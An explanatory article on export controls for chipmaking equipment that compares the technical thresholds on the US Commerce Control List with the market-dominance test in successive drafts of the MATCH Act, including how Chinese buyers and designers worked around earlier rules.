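# Export controls on chipmaking equipment: technical thresholds or market dominance as the test of what is controlled

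## What is chipmaking equipment, and how do export controls reach it?

Chipmaking equipment is the machines, parts and software that factories use to turn silicon discs into computer chips. The legal term is semiconductor manufacturing equipment. A few companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan build the most advanced machines, and China has long been among their largest customers. An export control requires a company to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Since 2018 the US government has tightened its controls to slow China's progress in advanced chips, and the Dutch and Japanese governments have added their own.

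Each of these governments has to decide which machines to cover, and the US Congress is now considering a new way to do so. It has added the MATCH Act, which would give allies 150 days to match US restrictions, to the annual US defence bill (Stan, 2026, *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act*).

### The path of a wafer

A chip begins as part of a wafer, a polished disc of almost pure silicon, usually 300 millimetres across. In a chip factory, or fab, the wafer goes through hundreds of process steps on dozens of kinds of machine. A new fab costs $10–20 billion, and equipment makes up 70–80% of that, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an overview by the AI policy think tank IAPS. Individual machines cost from $5–10 million to nearly $400 million.

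The main steps follow much the same order everywhere, which Li describes for the Dutch toolmaker ASML in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*. First a deposition machine lays a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material on the wafer. The leading makers of deposition machines are Applied Materials and Lam Research, both American, and Tokyo Electron of Japan. A coating machine, most often one of Tokyo Electron's, then spreads a light-sensitive layer called resist over the film.

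Next, a lithography machine shines light through a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, and its optics shrink that pattern onto the resist. The light chemically changes the resist where it lands, so a developing liquid can wash part of the resist away and leave the pattern behind. ASML leads in lithography, and the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon build some of the less advanced kinds of machine.

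An etching machine then removes the film wherever the resist no longer protects it, using either reactive gases or a chemical bath. The same three companies lead in etching as in deposition. For some layers, an ion implanter then fires charged atoms into the silicon to adjust how well it conducts. Between steps, other machines clean and inspect the wafer. According to the online guide *Semiconductor equipment*, inspection tools measure line widths, film thickness, defects, and how well each layer lines up with the one below. KLA, an American company, leads in inspection.

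The cycle then repeats for the next layer. A chip has dozens of layers, and going from design to finished product can take more than three months. No machine in the sequence is much use without the others, so a country that leads in only one or two families of machines has some control over the whole factory.

### Lithography, nodes and multi-patterning

Lithography gets most of the attention in export policy because it determines how small the features on a chip can be. The limit for a single pass follows from a formula known as the Rayleigh criterion:

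smallest feature = k × wavelength of the light ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor k depends on the process and cannot go below about 0.25 in a single exposure. A toolmaker can therefore print finer patterns by shortening the wavelength or raising the numerical aperture.

The older type of machine, called a dry machine, has air between the lens and the wafer. The aperture cannot exceed 1 in air, and MKS's *Deep UV Photolithography*, a supplier's technical guide, puts the conventional limit for deep ultraviolet (DUV) light of 193 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre) at features of about 65 nm. Immersion machines use the same light but send it through a layer of water. ASML developed its version in 2003, and ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* gives an aperture of 1.35 for the best immersion machines. Dividing 193 nm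 by 1.35 gives 143 nm, and multiplying that by a k of about 0.27 gives a smallest feature close to the 38 nm stated in ASML's *Light and lasers*.

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Almost all materials, including air and glass, absorb this light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines. According to its *EUV lithography systems*, it spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years. The first generation of machines prints 13 nm features, according to ASML product text on eTesters, a directory of test equipment.

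| Kind of machine | Wavelength | Between optics and wafer | Finest feature in one pass | Makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 365, 248 or 193 nm | Air | About 65 nm | ASML, Nikon, Canon |
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | Water | About 38 nm | ASML, Nikon |
| EUV (first generation) | 13.5 nm | Vacuum | About 13 nm | ASML |

In 2019 the first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government to block sales of EUV machines to China, which has never received one for production. Immersion DUV machines are the most advanced that toolmakers still sell there, and China has imported hundreds of them from the Netherlands, according to the Vandenberg Coalition's *PRIMER* (2026), a briefing in favour of the MATCH Act. Even the best fabs also use dry machines, because only the most intricate layers of an advanced chip need the most advanced lithography.

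Chipmakers name each generation of their process, or node, after a length, such as 28 nm, 7 nm or 3 nm. A smaller number means a later generation with more transistors in the same area. The number matched a physical dimension on older chips, and one US regulation in the eCFR, an online edition of federal rules, ties "the 28-nanometer generation" to a transistor part at least 28 nm long. On recent chips the number is only a name. For example, chipmakers produce "3 nm" chips on EUV machines that cannot print anything finer than 13 nm in a single pass.

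A chipmaker can produce patterns finer than the single-pass limit by printing one layer in several passes, which is called multi-patterning. Suppose an immersion machine prints lines 38 nm wide with 38 nm gaps, so the pattern repeats every 76 nm. The fab etches that pattern, trimming the lines to 19 nm, then coats the wafer again and prints a second set of lines midway between the first. The pattern now repeats every 38 nm. Another method needs only one exposure. A deposition machine coats the sides of each printed line with a thin film, an etching machine removes the original line, and the two side films remain as narrower lines. Repeating these steps gives four lines for every one printed.

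Every extra pass takes machine time and adds chances for defects. The alignment between exposures, which engineers call overlay, also has to be very good. If the second set of lines in the example lands 3 nm to one side, gaps that should all measure 19 nm alternate between 16 and 22 nm. MKS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing* explains that EUV reduces the need for these extra passes. Without EUV, a chipmaker can still make finer chips with immersion machines, good overlay and a great deal of deposition and etching. China's chipmakers have taken that route, and according to IAPS they have made some AI chips, but in lower quantities and of lower quality. The machines worth controlling therefore include more than lithography machines.

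### What the controls are for

The official aim of the controls is to limit China's capacity to make advanced chips, above all those for artificial intelligence and military use. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs the controls, gave its reasons in a December 2024 rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*. The uses it fears include weapons design, AI systems with military applications and mass surveillance. China could buy such chips or make them at home, so the Bureau controls the equipment as well as the chips. China's policy of merging civilian and military research makes it harder to supply civilian users without also supplying the military.

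The controls also have an economic aim. In 2014, China announced that it wanted a world-leading industry in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030. According to the Congressional Research Service report *U.S. Export Controls and China*, the United States has tried to use its controls to slow that effort and preserve the American lead.

IAPS expects China's AI chip output in 2026 to be only 1–2% of that of US companies, and attributes much of the gap to the equipment controls. Their exact share is hard to estimate, because China started behind and would have trailed for some years even without any controls.

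These aims compete with the wish to keep toolmakers profitable and ahead of their rivals. Sales to China bring in money that companies can spend on the next generation of machines. US exports of chipmaking equipment to China more than doubled from 2014 to 2019, before the controls tightened (Khan, 2020, *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*). A control that binds only one country's companies may also shift orders to their foreign competitors. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the MATCH Act, complains that American toolmakers already face tougher rules than their Dutch and Japanese competitors.

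Some also worry that controls push Chinese chipmakers to buy from Chinese toolmakers, who then improve faster. Others answer that China was pursuing self-reliance anyway and shuts out foreign firms once Chinese firms can do the work. The Congressional Research Service reports both views without choosing between them. As a compromise, the Bureau has aimed its controls at advanced production while trying to spare ordinary commercial supply chains. It concedes that such targeted controls are more complex than broad ones.

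### How a US control works

A company that wants to ship a machine must first check whether US export rules cover the machine. The rules apply to everything in the United States and to every item of US origin, wherever it now is. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* cautions that an item can fall under the regulations and still need no licence.

The company next looks for the item on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a code and a description, often with performance figures, and the more advanced chipmaking machines are mostly listed under 3B001. The entry and the destination together determine whether the company needs a licence, which is permission for a particular export.

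If it does, much depends on how officials review the application. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its merits. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve. In January 2026, for example, the Bureau moved some advanced Nvidia chips bound for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, although the chips themselves had not changed. By May, according to the Congressional Research Service, it had reportedly approved sales to ten Chinese firms.

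A government can define the scope of an export control in three ways. It can control by item, naming the kind of machine. It can control by end use or end user, requiring a licence depending on what the machine is for or who receives it. Or it can control countrywide, requiring a licence for every buyer in China. Real controls combine these approaches. According to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, the December 2024 rules have two lists, one of equipment restricted throughout a country and one of further equipment restricted only for certain uses and users.

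The main tool for controlling end users is the Entity List, a register of organisations that the US government regards as a risk. In 2018, for example, the Bureau listed Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory-chip maker accused of stealing American trade secrets, and set a presumption that licences to export to it would be denied. The company had just built a $6 billion plant and was still bringing its machines into service. Khan recounts that staff from Applied Materials left on the day of the announcement, and that engineers from KLA, Lam Research and ASML soon followed. Khan suggests that ASML may have complied because its lithography machines had little value there without the American deposition, etching and inspection tools. Fujian Jinhua halted operations in 2019.

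That case was easy because it involved a single company with a single plant. Controls on named buyers work less well against a large group that can order through affiliates or new companies, and US officials have had trouble inspecting sites in China to see who is using which tools. Countrywide controls don't depend on identifying the buyer, but they cost toolmakers more because they also stop sales to fabs that make chips for cars and washing machines. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, accepts that cost and calls for a large expansion of countrywide controls, on the grounds that much important equipment is off limits to only a few named buyers.

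### Machines made outside the United States

Many chipmaking machines are made outside the United States. Two rules extend US jurisdiction to some of them, one based on how the machine was made and the other on what it contains.

Under the foreign direct product rule, the US government claims jurisdiction over goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. The rule has several versions for different goods and destinations, including one for chipmaking equipment. For example, a toolmaker in Singapore might build an etching machine of a kind on the US list. The machine has no American parts, but it contains a control chip from a Taiwanese fab that runs on American equipment. If the machine is bound for China, that chip brings the whole machine under US rules, and the toolmaker needs a US licence. Few fabs do without American equipment, so the rule's potential reach is very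 wide, but the US government exempts shipments from some allied countries, including Japan and the Netherlands.

Under the de minimis rule, most foreign products bound for China fall under US jurisdiction if controlled US content exceeds 25% of their value. At that threshold, a $10 million foreign machine is covered if it contains more than $2.5 million of controlled American parts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *De minimis Rules Guidelines* define controlled content as US items that would themselves need a licence, or a licence exception, for the same destination, so ordinary American screws and cables do not count.

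The government can also set the share at zero, as it has for a range of advanced chipmaking machines bound for China. US rules then apply to any machine that contains even one American chip of a listed kind, whatever the chip's price, with similar exemptions for allies.

Both rules depend on a government first deciding which kinds of machine to control. Under a technical threshold, it controls a machine because of its measurable performance, such as how fine a pattern it can print or how precisely it aligns one layer with the last. Under a market-dominance test, which the MATCH Act uses, it controls a machine because China has no comparable supply of its own or because a few allied companies hold the market.

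## How do technical thresholds decide which tools are controlled?

Technical thresholds on the Commerce Control List are numerical conditions in its entries. Three entries matter most for chipmaking equipment, and the MATCH Act would use entries of this kind as a minimum list.

The strictest entry is 3B001, which covers machines for making chips. A toolmaker needs a licence to ship most of the advanced machines it lists to any buyer in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. If the buyer's factory makes only older types of chips, officials generally review the application case by case. 3B002 covers machines for testing and inspection, including those that check the masks (patterned plates) used in EUV lithography.

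The Bureau of Industry and Security created the third entry, 3B993, in December 2024 for machines that help to make advanced chips but also have legitimate uses in older factories. The Bureau considers that these machines "do not warrant nationwide license requirements or a presumption of denial", so whether a licence is needed depends on who is buying and what the factory makes. Machines that meet none of these descriptions mostly fall into a catch-all entry, 3B991, and older Chinese factories can generally buy them without a licence.

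Most entries set several conditions, and a machine must meet all of them to be covered. For example, one kind of etching machine falls under 3B001 only if it has a pulsed radio-frequency power source, gas valves that switch in under 300 milliseconds, and a wafer holder with at least 20 separately adjustable temperature zones. The same machine with 19 zones falls outside 3B001 but still under 3B993, where the figures are 500 milliseconds and 10 zones. The Bureau has set a strict and a looser threshold like this for several types of machine. The table shows one condition for each type.

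| Machine | Property | 3B001 | 3B993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion lithography | Overlay | 1.50 nm or less | Above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nm |
| Nanoimprint lithography, which stamps the pattern | Overlay | Below 1.5 nm | Above 1.5 and up to 4.0 nm |
| Dry etching | Temperature zones in the wafer holder | 20 or more | 10 or more |
| Deposition of insulating films | Spacing of the features it can fill | Under 45 nm | Under 100 nm |
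| Deposition for memory-chip capacitors | Depth of a hole relative to its width | Over 200:1 | Over 50:1 |

### Resolution and the choice of K

Entry 3B001 covers any lithography machine that projects patterns with light of a wavelength shorter than 193 nm, whatever else it can do. This includes every EUV machine. If the wavelength is 193 nm or more, the entry covers the machine only if it also meets two conditions, one on resolution and one on overlay.

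The condition on resolution is a "minimum resolvable feature size" of 45 nm or less. The regulation gives a formula for it:

minimum resolvable feature size = wavelength × K ÷ numerical aperture

This is the Rayleigh criterion, except that K is a constant, so any two people with the same data sheet get the same answer.

The best immersion machines have a wavelength of 193 nm and an aperture of 1.35. The result depends on which K the regulation uses:

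- With a K of 0.35, 193 × 0.35 ÷ 1.35 is about 50 nm, and the machine is outside the 45 nm limit.
- With a K of 0.25, 193 × 0.25 ÷ 1.35 is about 36 nm, and the machine is inside it.

US rules have used both values of K. Westcon-Comstor's *Annex a ECCN categories*, a list compiled by a technology distributor, reproduces an older text of 3B001 with the 45 nm limit and a K of 0.35. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) keeps the same limit but sets K at 0.25 from 17 November 2023. The change in K alone moved the best immersion machines from 5 nm outside the limit to 9 nm inside it.

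Under the old K of 0.35, a 193 nm machine needed an aperture of at least 1.50 to reach 45 nm, which no immersion machine has. The new K of 0.25 lowered the required aperture to 1.07. Good immersion machines easily exceed that, but dry machines have apertures below 1. The new K therefore put the boundary roughly between dry machines, which print through air, and immersion machines, which print through water.

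ASML gives the resolution of these machines as 38 nm. The old K produced a figure about a third coarser than that, and the new K produces one that is slightly finer. The Bureau's explanation of this part of the rule describes the new overlay limits and refers to advances in immersion lithography but does not mention K, so readers can find the change only by comparing the old and new texts.

### Overlay

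Nearly all modern immersion machines would fall under 3B001 if resolution were the only test, but only some of them meet the overlay condition. The regulation measures overlay as dedicated chuck overlay, which is how accurately a machine lines up a new pattern with one it printed earlier. Errors tend to be larger when different machines print the two layers, so this measure is close to a best case.

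Machines at 1.50 nm or less fall under 3B001, the stricter control, and those above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm fall under 3B993. ASML's NXT:2000i and its successors are in 3B001, while the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i are in 3B993.

The Bureau chose overlay because multi-patterning depends on it. In the earlier example, the gaps between lines should all be 19 nm. If the second exposure lands 1.5 nm to one side, the gaps alternate between 17.5 and 20.5 nm. If it lands 2.4 nm to one side, they alternate between 16.6 and 21.4 nm, and more chips will fail, but some will still work. The overlay limits therefore sort machines by how well they make advanced chips, not by whether they can make them at all.

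Some inspection machines improve overlay by measuring the shape of a wafer before exposure, or the alignment of its layers afterwards, and sending corrections to the lithography machine. A factory can use them to get better results from a lithography machine in the looser band. In December 2024 the Bureau added machines of this kind to 3B993. It also added controls on software that splits one layer's pattern between several exposures, and on any upgrade that lets a listed immersion machine process over 1% more wafers per hour.

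### Which factories count as advanced

Many machines work equally well for old chips and new ones, so their specifications reveal little about what a buyer will make. For that reason the Bureau sets thresholds for factories too. A US exporter needs a licence for any item, even one that appears nowhere on the list, if it knows that the item will help to make chips at a Chinese facility that produces "advanced-node integrated circuits". The definition has a separate test for each main kind of chip:

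- **Logic chips**, which process data, count as advanced if they belong to the 16/14 nm generation or a later one, or if their transistors are non-planar, meaning that they stand up from the surface of the silicon.
- **NAND chips**, which store data when the power is off, count if they have 128 or more layers of memory cells.
- **DRAM chips**, which hold the data that a processor is working on, count under the December 2024 rule if a memory cell takes up less than 0.0019 square micrometres, or if the chip holds more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre.

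The test for logic chips uses both the name of the generation and the shape of the transistor, which is visible under a microscope.

The DRAM test replaced an older one that was easier to design around. Until December 2024, a DRAM chip counted as advanced if its half-pitch, which is half the distance from one line to the next, was 18 nm or less. In the usual layout, a memory cell covers six squares with sides of one half-pitch, so an 18 nm cell has an area of 6 × 18², or 1,944 square nanometres. That is just over 0.0019 square micrometres, so the new limit is almost the same as the old one for an ordinary chip.

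The two limits give different results for a more compact layout, in which each cell takes up four squares. At a half-pitch of 19 nm, such a cell has an area of 4 × 19², or 1,444 square nanometres. This is a quarter smaller than the ordinary 18 nm cell, but it did not count as advanced under the old limit. Chipmakers could also get around the old limit by stacking layers of DRAM without shrinking the cells. The Bureau was most concerned about high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that sits beside the processor in AI chips. It now divides the capacity of the whole stack by its footprint, so a stack of eight layers is treated as eight times as dense as a single layer.

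Six weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) changed the regulations again, amending both the control list and the definitions section.

An exporter often does not know what a factory makes. The exporter needs a licence if it knows that its equipment will be used to make chips in China but does not know whether the chips are advanced. Suppliers of parts and materials objected that there may be several intermediaries between them and the factory. The Bureau accepted that this could make compliance hard for some companies but kept the rule, and added that Chinese firms could reduce the rule's effect by being open about their capabilities.

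### What each round of rules was meant to fix

Before 2022, the Bureau had removed some tools from the list. In 2015 it dropped a type of dry etching machine from 3B001 because buyers could get it from countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty governments that agree on common export control lists. It had also dropped a group of deposition machines, partly because buyers could get them elsewhere.

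The October 2022 rule created a new entry, 3B090, for deposition machines that the Bureau considered essential for advanced chips, and set the first thresholds for factories. It did not change the lithography entry, so immersion machines, with a calculated minimum feature size of 50 nm, stayed outside it. Only the rules about buyers and factories limited their sale.

The Bureau then asked for comments and received 43 relevant responses, some of which pointed out errors in the new thresholds. One paragraph of 3B090 covered machines that fill gaps with tungsten. A commenter noted that factories had used such machines for more than twenty years to make chips of the 90 nm generation and older, and the Bureau narrowed the wording. Another paragraph, on thin layers of cobalt, also covered machines widely used for 65 nm chips, and the Bureau dropped it. The paragraph on plating wafers with cobalt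 was too narrow. It covered electroplating but not electroless plating, a different method with the same result, so the Bureau added it.

The phrase "capable of" caused a more general problem. A versatile machine may be capable of an advanced step that its maker never designed it for, and the Bureau decided that the phrase could cover machines for making older chips. In the October 2023 rule it mostly wrote "designed for" or "designed to" instead. The same rule abolished 3B090 and moved its contents into 3B001, lowered K, introduced the overlay limits, and extended the controls from China and Macau to all countries under a US arms embargo.

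Some of the Bureau's thresholds covered too much. In December 2024 it moved seven kinds of machine from 3B001 to 3B993 because older factories commonly used them. These included the immersion machines in the looser overlay band. Since November 2023, a machine in that band under US jurisdiction had needed a licence for any buyer in China. After the move, it needed one only for certain buyers and uses.

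Other thresholds covered too little. Two paragraphs on deposition machines used to apply only to machines that kept the wafer in a high vacuum or an inert gas between steps. The Bureau removed that condition because pressure varies between designs, and machines with the same performance could fall on different sides of the threshold. It also deleted a 2023 paragraph on the deposition of tungsten compounds because it found that the paragraph's figures did not match the machines it was meant to cover. Other paragraphs already covered those machines.

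The last problem was that companies could make a listed machine outside the United States. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gave the example of a Lam Research etching chamber that is essential for the newest kind of transistor. Lam could not ship the chamber to China from its American factories. According to the analysis, it could legally sell the same chamber from its factory in Malaysia, even to an advanced Chinese chipmaker, if no American took part in making, selling, installing or servicing it. The chamber met the technical threshold, but when made and sold this way it was outside US jurisdiction. The Bureau aimed its new foreign direct product rule for chipmaking equipment at sales like this.

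### Buying and designing around the limits

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was shipping 7 nm-class chips by 2023. They included a phone processor for the Chinese technology company Huawei and, later, Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip. SMIC made them using immersion machines and multi-patterning. All of those machines had been outside the 45 nm limit under the old K value. Patel and colleagues put SMIC about five years behind the leading Taiwanese chipmaker, TSMC, and report rumours that many of its larger chips are faulty. The controls on EUV probably explain part of that gap, but the threshold for immersion machines came too late to stop SMIC reaching 7 nm.

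The thresholds for factories created a different loophole, because US rules treat each building as a separate facility. According to Patel and colleagues, two SMIC buildings share an enclosed bridge with an automated track that carries wafers between them. One building was on the Entity List and made advanced chips, while the other officially made older chips and could import most kinds of equipment. A wafer from the advanced building could cross the bridge for a step on an imported machine and then return. The analysts infer from the layout that this happens, but do not document particular wafers or machines.

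Five weeks after they published, the Bureau issued a warning sign for exporters that applies to this case. If a factory for older chips is physically connected to one for advanced chips, the exporter must treat them as a single facility unless the exporter can show that the older-chip factory takes no part in advanced production.

Patel and colleagues also describe unlisted companies that build next to listed ones, sometimes without a bridge between them. In one case, a start-up called Pengjin was building across the street from PXW, a listed maker of advanced chips. Both belonged to a network that the analysts link to Huawei. They estimate that this network spent $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024, which would make it the fourth-largest buyer in the world, though their firm openly argues for tighter controls. The estimate does not show how many of the machines were used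 to make advanced chips.

Machines can also go to a warehouse before going to a factory. Under the December 2024 rule, moving a machine from the warehouse to the originally intended factory does not require a new licence. Moving it to a different factory can require one, but such a move is hard to detect. In 2023, when a commenter raised the resale of whole production lines, the Bureau answered that toolmakers usually have staff on site who help run the machines, and that some licences require an import certificate from the Chinese government.

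The memory-chip maker CXMT got outside a threshold without changing its manufacturing process. According to Patel and colleagues, its DRAM process had a half-pitch of 18 nm, which the October 2022 limit covered. The October 2023 rule introduced a new way of calculating half-pitch, which put the same process a nanometre or two above the limit. CXMT also renamed the process, from 17 or 18.5 nm to 19 nm. Patel and colleagues suggest that lobbying by toolmakers may have played a part, but offer no direct evidence. The Bureau wrote that it intended the DRAM test of December 2024 to prevent future workarounds without changing the current effect of the controls, so the test was not meant to reverse the result for CXMT.

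Patel and colleagues report that equipment sales to China also rose steeply because buyers stocked up, expecting the government to close the gaps. A threshold makes this easier because buyers can tell exactly which machines will need a licence and order those first. A delay before a rule takes effect can also help them. The October 2023 rule appeared on 25 October and took effect on 17 November. For most of the new list entries of December 2024, exporters had until the end of that month to comply, and machines already on their way to port on 6 January 2025 had until 3 February to complete the journey.

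Chip designers also redesigned AI chips to avoid a threshold. The October 2022 rule covered chips that combined high computing performance with data links of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the same computing performance but links cut to 400 gigabytes per second, and sold it in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed link speed from the test, which brought the A800 under the controls. For high-bandwidth memory, the Bureau tried to prevent a redesign in advance by limiting bandwidth per square millimetre. A limit on total bandwidth would have let a designer replace one large stack with several small ones.

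The thresholds did stop some sales. Lam's finance chief told investors that a Chinese NAND maker, perhaps the company's largest customer, had bought heavily in 2022 and "went away in '23" after the rules came out. Patel and colleagues quote him to show that Lam recovered within a year, but his account also shows that a threshold can cut off a factory clearly above it. The evasions Patel and colleagues describe mostly involve buyers that could claim to fall below a threshold.

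### The case for thresholds

The main argument for technical thresholds is that a company can apply them to its own products. An engineer at a toolmaker knows the wavelength, aperture and overlay of each model and can classify it in an afternoon. Rules about the buyer are much harder to apply. Several companies told the Bureau that two exporters could investigate the same Chinese factory and reach different conclusions, so one would sell to it and the other would not. They asked for a published list of advanced factories. The Bureau agreed to name more companies on the Entity List but said no such list would be complete and exporters would still have to do their own checks.

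Thresholds are also easier to enforce. In a dispute over an immersion machine, the court would need the machine's specifications and a one-line formula. The US export control law states that controls are effective only if people inside and outside government clearly understand which items they cover.

That clarity depends on good drafting. The definition of overlay does not describe a standard test, and toolmakers supply the figure themselves, so they have some room to choose how to rate a machine close to 1.50 nm. Small errors also matter more in a rule that depends on exact numbers. In explaining the DRAM test, the Bureau gave the density limit in gigabits but then described measuring capacity in gigabytes, which are eight times larger.

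The third argument is that allied governments can copy a number into their own law without sharing Washington's opinion of a particular Chinese company. The Bureau moved the contents of 3B090 into 3B001 partly because it expected other governments to adopt the same controls and thought a familiar entry would make this easier. The United States also follows its partners. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) added chipmaking and quantum items to the US list to match controls they had introduced.

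Some US rules depend on whether another country controls the same item. For immersion machines in the looser overlay band, the Bureau set the de minimis share at zero when the machine is for advanced chips, but it exempted machines from any country that has the same item on its own control list. The Netherlands and Japan have their own lists, which officials can compare with the American one entry by entry.

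## How would a market-dominance test decide which tools are controlled?

The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) would write a market-dominance test into US law while keeping parts of the existing control list as a minimum.

### Three different tests

The phrase "market dominance" can refer to any of three things:

- the share of the world market that allied companies hold
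- whether the restricted country can make enough of the product for itself
- whether its product is as good as the allied one.

These can give different answers for the same machine. Suppose allied toolmakers sell 70% of the world's machines of some type, and Chinese toolmakers sell the other 30%, all in China. If the Chinese machines meet all of China's needs, controlling the allied machines would achieve little, even though allies dominate the world market. Now suppose Chinese toolmakers sell 60% of the world's machines of another type, but none of theirs is precise enough for advanced chips. Allied companies would hold a minority of that market, yet China would depend on them for the machines it most needs.

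The MATCH Act's criteria are self-supply and quality. None of its published versions from April to June 2026 sets a threshold for world market share. The April versions refer to the "global market leader", but only to identify the product that officials should compare with the Chinese one.

The US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a June proposal to add the bill to the annual defence bill, covers any product that officials determine "no country of concern produces in high volume and with capabilities comparable" to American and allied products. Lawmakers call products that meet this test "key chokepoint semiconductor manufacturing equipment" (chokepoint equipment). The countries of concern are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Iran, North Korea and Russia. The Secretary of State can add other countries under a US arms embargo.

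Because of the word "and", a product would fall outside the test only if China made it both in high volume and to a comparable standard. The allied version is still chokepoint equipment if Chinese toolmakers build thousands of mediocre machines, or if they build an excellent machine but only a handful a year.

The product must also be one that US export rules apply to or could apply to. This condition excludes very few products, because under the bill any foreign machine meets it if it contains a chip presumed to be made with American technology or equipment.

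### How the definition changed

Congress has published several versions of the test. The table compares the four from April to June.

| Version | How much a country of concern must make | Product for comparison | Minimum list | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, 2 April | "High volume", undefined | The global market leader's | Four named types of tool, items already under countrywide licensing, and presumptively all of 3B001, 3B002 and 3B993 | Five years |
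| Senate bill, 13 April | 75% of current demand in all countries of concern | The global market leader's | The same four types, items already under countrywide licensing, and 3B993 unless officials find that an item fails the test | None |
| House substitute, 20 April | "High volume", undefined | The global market leader's | 3B001, 3B002, immersion machines, and items that the US or an ally already presumptively refuses to license | Five years |
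| House amendment, 16 June | "High volume", undefined | Those of the US and allied supplier countries | 3B001, 3B002 and immersion machines | Five years |

The original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), named four types of tool that would be covered "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics": immersion lithography machines, cryogenic etching machines, cobalt deposition machines, and the tools that make through-silicon vias. Cryogenic etching cools the wafer far below freezing to cut deep, narrow holes. Through-silicon vias are vertical connections through a chip, which manufacturers use to stack memory.

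The first House bill left "high volume" and "comparable" undefined. Eleven days later, senators introduced a version that defined both. Under the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), a country of concern makes enough of a product if its output could meet 75% of current demand from all countries of concern together. Suppose chipmakers in those countries buy 400 machines of one type a year. If Chinese toolmakers build 280, they meet 70% of demand, and the allied machine is chokepoint equipment. If they build 300, they reach 75%, and whether the allied machine is chokepoint equipment depends on the quality of the Chinese machines.

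The 75% figure would depend on how many machines chipmakers were buying. If Chinese chipmakers expected a ban and stockpiled, ordering 500 machines instead of 400, the same 300 Chinese-made machines would meet only 60% of demand, and China would look less able to supply itself. The figure also counts only what toolmakers produce, so it would understate the strength of a company with idle capacity.

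Under the Senate bill, a Chinese machine is comparable in quality if advanced chipmakers based outside the countries of concern would prefer it to the market leader's for high-volume production, or have no preference between the two. They would weigh cost, throughput, reliability, precision and "any other relevant factors". A Chinese machine that is slightly slower but much cheaper could therefore pass.

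This test usefully relies on the judgement of people who buy such machines, but few of them are free to buy Chinese ones. A chipmaker in Taiwan or the United States might reject a Chinese machine for fear of future sanctions or of losing customers. The bill is unclear on whether such fears are a relevant factor. If they are, almost no Chinese machine would count as comparable, however well it worked.

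A week after the Senate bill, Representative Michael Baumgartner, the Washington Republican who had introduced the House bill, offered a replacement text. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) added the word "chokepoint" to the definition, kept the undefined terms and dropped all four named types of tool. It also softened the licensing policy from denial to a presumption of denial.

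The substitute also changed the timing of the comparison. Both original bills tied it to the date the Act became law, so later improvements in Chinese machines might not have counted. The substitute removed that date, so officials could consider China's progress at each review.

The June amendment changed which product a Chinese machine is compared with. Under the April wording, officials would have had to identify the company with the largest market share and use its product for the comparison. If that company were Chinese, they would have been comparing its machine with itself. The June wording instead uses "the product sold by the United States and allied supplier countries", so world market share is no longer part of the test.

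The June wording is less precise about quality than the April wording. Three allied companies might sell the same kind of etching machine, and a Chinese machine might match the weakest of the three but not the best. Under the April wording, the Chinese machine would have to match the leader's. The June wording does not specify which of the three it would have to match.

The June definition is also circular. An allied supplier country is one that makes chokepoint equipment and is not a country of concern, but officials need to know which countries are allied suppliers before they can decide what is chokepoint equipment. In practice the minimum list solves this, since the Netherlands and Japan make machines on it.

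The definition quoted here is from the June text. House and Senate negotiators released a further text on 8 December that changed at least some of the bill. Stan reports that the December text gives allies 150 days to match US controls, down from 240 in the June amendment. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Reuters that negotiators had softened the original bill, but that it would still ban the use of US technology in several advanced tools that companies may currently sell to China (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

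### The minimum list

The June amendment counts some machines as chokepoint equipment regardless of what officials conclude about Chinese supply. These include everything in 3B001 and 3B002. The amendment takes only paragraph f.1, on lithography machines, from the looser entry, 3B993, and leaves out one of that paragraph's conditions, 3B993.f.1.b.2.

That condition is the one on overlay. Leaving it out means that a machine only has to meet the 45 nm condition on resolution. The effect on immersion machines is as follows:

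| Overlay of an immersion machine | US control now | Under the June minimum list |
|---|---|---|
| 1.50 nm or less | Countrywide | Countrywide |
| Above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nm | Certain buyers and uses | Countrywide |
| Above 2.40 nm | Mostly the catch-all entry | Countrywide |

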